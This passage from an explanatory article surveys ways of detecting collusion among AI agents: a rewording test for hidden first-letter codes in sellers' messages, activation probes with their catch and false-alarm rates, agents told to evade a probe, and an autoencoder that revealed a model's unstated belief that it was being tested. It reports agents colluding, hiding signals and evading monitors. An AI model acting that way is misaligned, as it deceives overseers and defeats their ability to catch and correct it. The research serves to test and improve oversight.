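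Denamganaï's test uses rewording instead. In some of the simulated markets, the first letter of one seller's message told another seller whether to keep or lower its price. Denamganaï reworded the messages without changing their meaning and replayed them to the second seller and to a fresh copy of the same model without the secret instructions. If only the second seller changed its price, the exact wording must have mattered to it. The difference between the two, which can be at most 1, was 0.59 in markets with the code alone and close to zero in markets without a code. Each condition had only ten markets, all with the same model. The colluding sellers also didn't know about the test, and one that recognised a replay could behave as if it had never learned the code.

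In principle, this method should suit dog whistles better than ordinary hints, because rewording "inner city" removes much of the signal. But if Barb said "I'm on shift then" instead of "I have to work", Alan would still understand that she wasn't going to the party. Denamganaï acknowledges that the test can't detect a code that depends on a message's meaning rather than its wording.

### Reading internal activity

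When an agent writes nothing suspicious, its internal activity may still reveal what it is doing. OpenAI already uses probes, which read this activity, as the first layer of its internal monitoring. The best probe in Mohsin and Rahman's study caught 86% of collusion attempts with a 1% false-positive rate, far more than any monitor that read the messages.

Much of that success came from detecting the secret instructions. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. A probe like this could still be useful if an attacker put instructions into an agent's input where the monitor couldn't see them. But it would also flag agents that had read the instructions and ignored them.

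Mohsin and Rahman tested whether a probe could detect the decision itself by giving agents the same instructions and letting them choose whether to join in. A probe trained on these choices separated the agents that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.98. But when used to monitor whole committees, it caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, and its worst false alarms were for agents that had coordinated honestly.

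The researchers also trained some agents to pursue the colluders' goal without any instructions. Both probes gave these agents higher scores than honest ones, even before anyone had publicly argued for the target. Turning the scores into reliable alarms was harder. With the thresholds from the main experiment, one probe flagged every colluding committee but also more than a fifth of the honest ones. The other raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding ones.

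Agents may also learn to avoid detection. When Mohsin and Rahman told colluding agents that a monitor was reading their internal activity and asked them to evade it, the probe caught 55% of attempts, down from 87%. Adjusting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss, but these agents were only following a prompt, and agents trained to beat the probe might evade it more often. Probes also need access to every agent's internal activity, so an overseer can't use them on another company's model if that model is available only through an online service.

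A probe gives a score but doesn't show what the agent has in mind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates internal activity into text. One model writes a description of the activity, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. The researchers train the two models together, so the descriptions have to preserve useful information. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

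A tool like this might one day show an overseer what an agent means by a word that looks innocent. But its training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so an overseer needs other evidence to check the descriptions. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Technical primer* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly warns that many monitoring techniques are new, and that researchers don't yet understand well how effective they are or where they fail.
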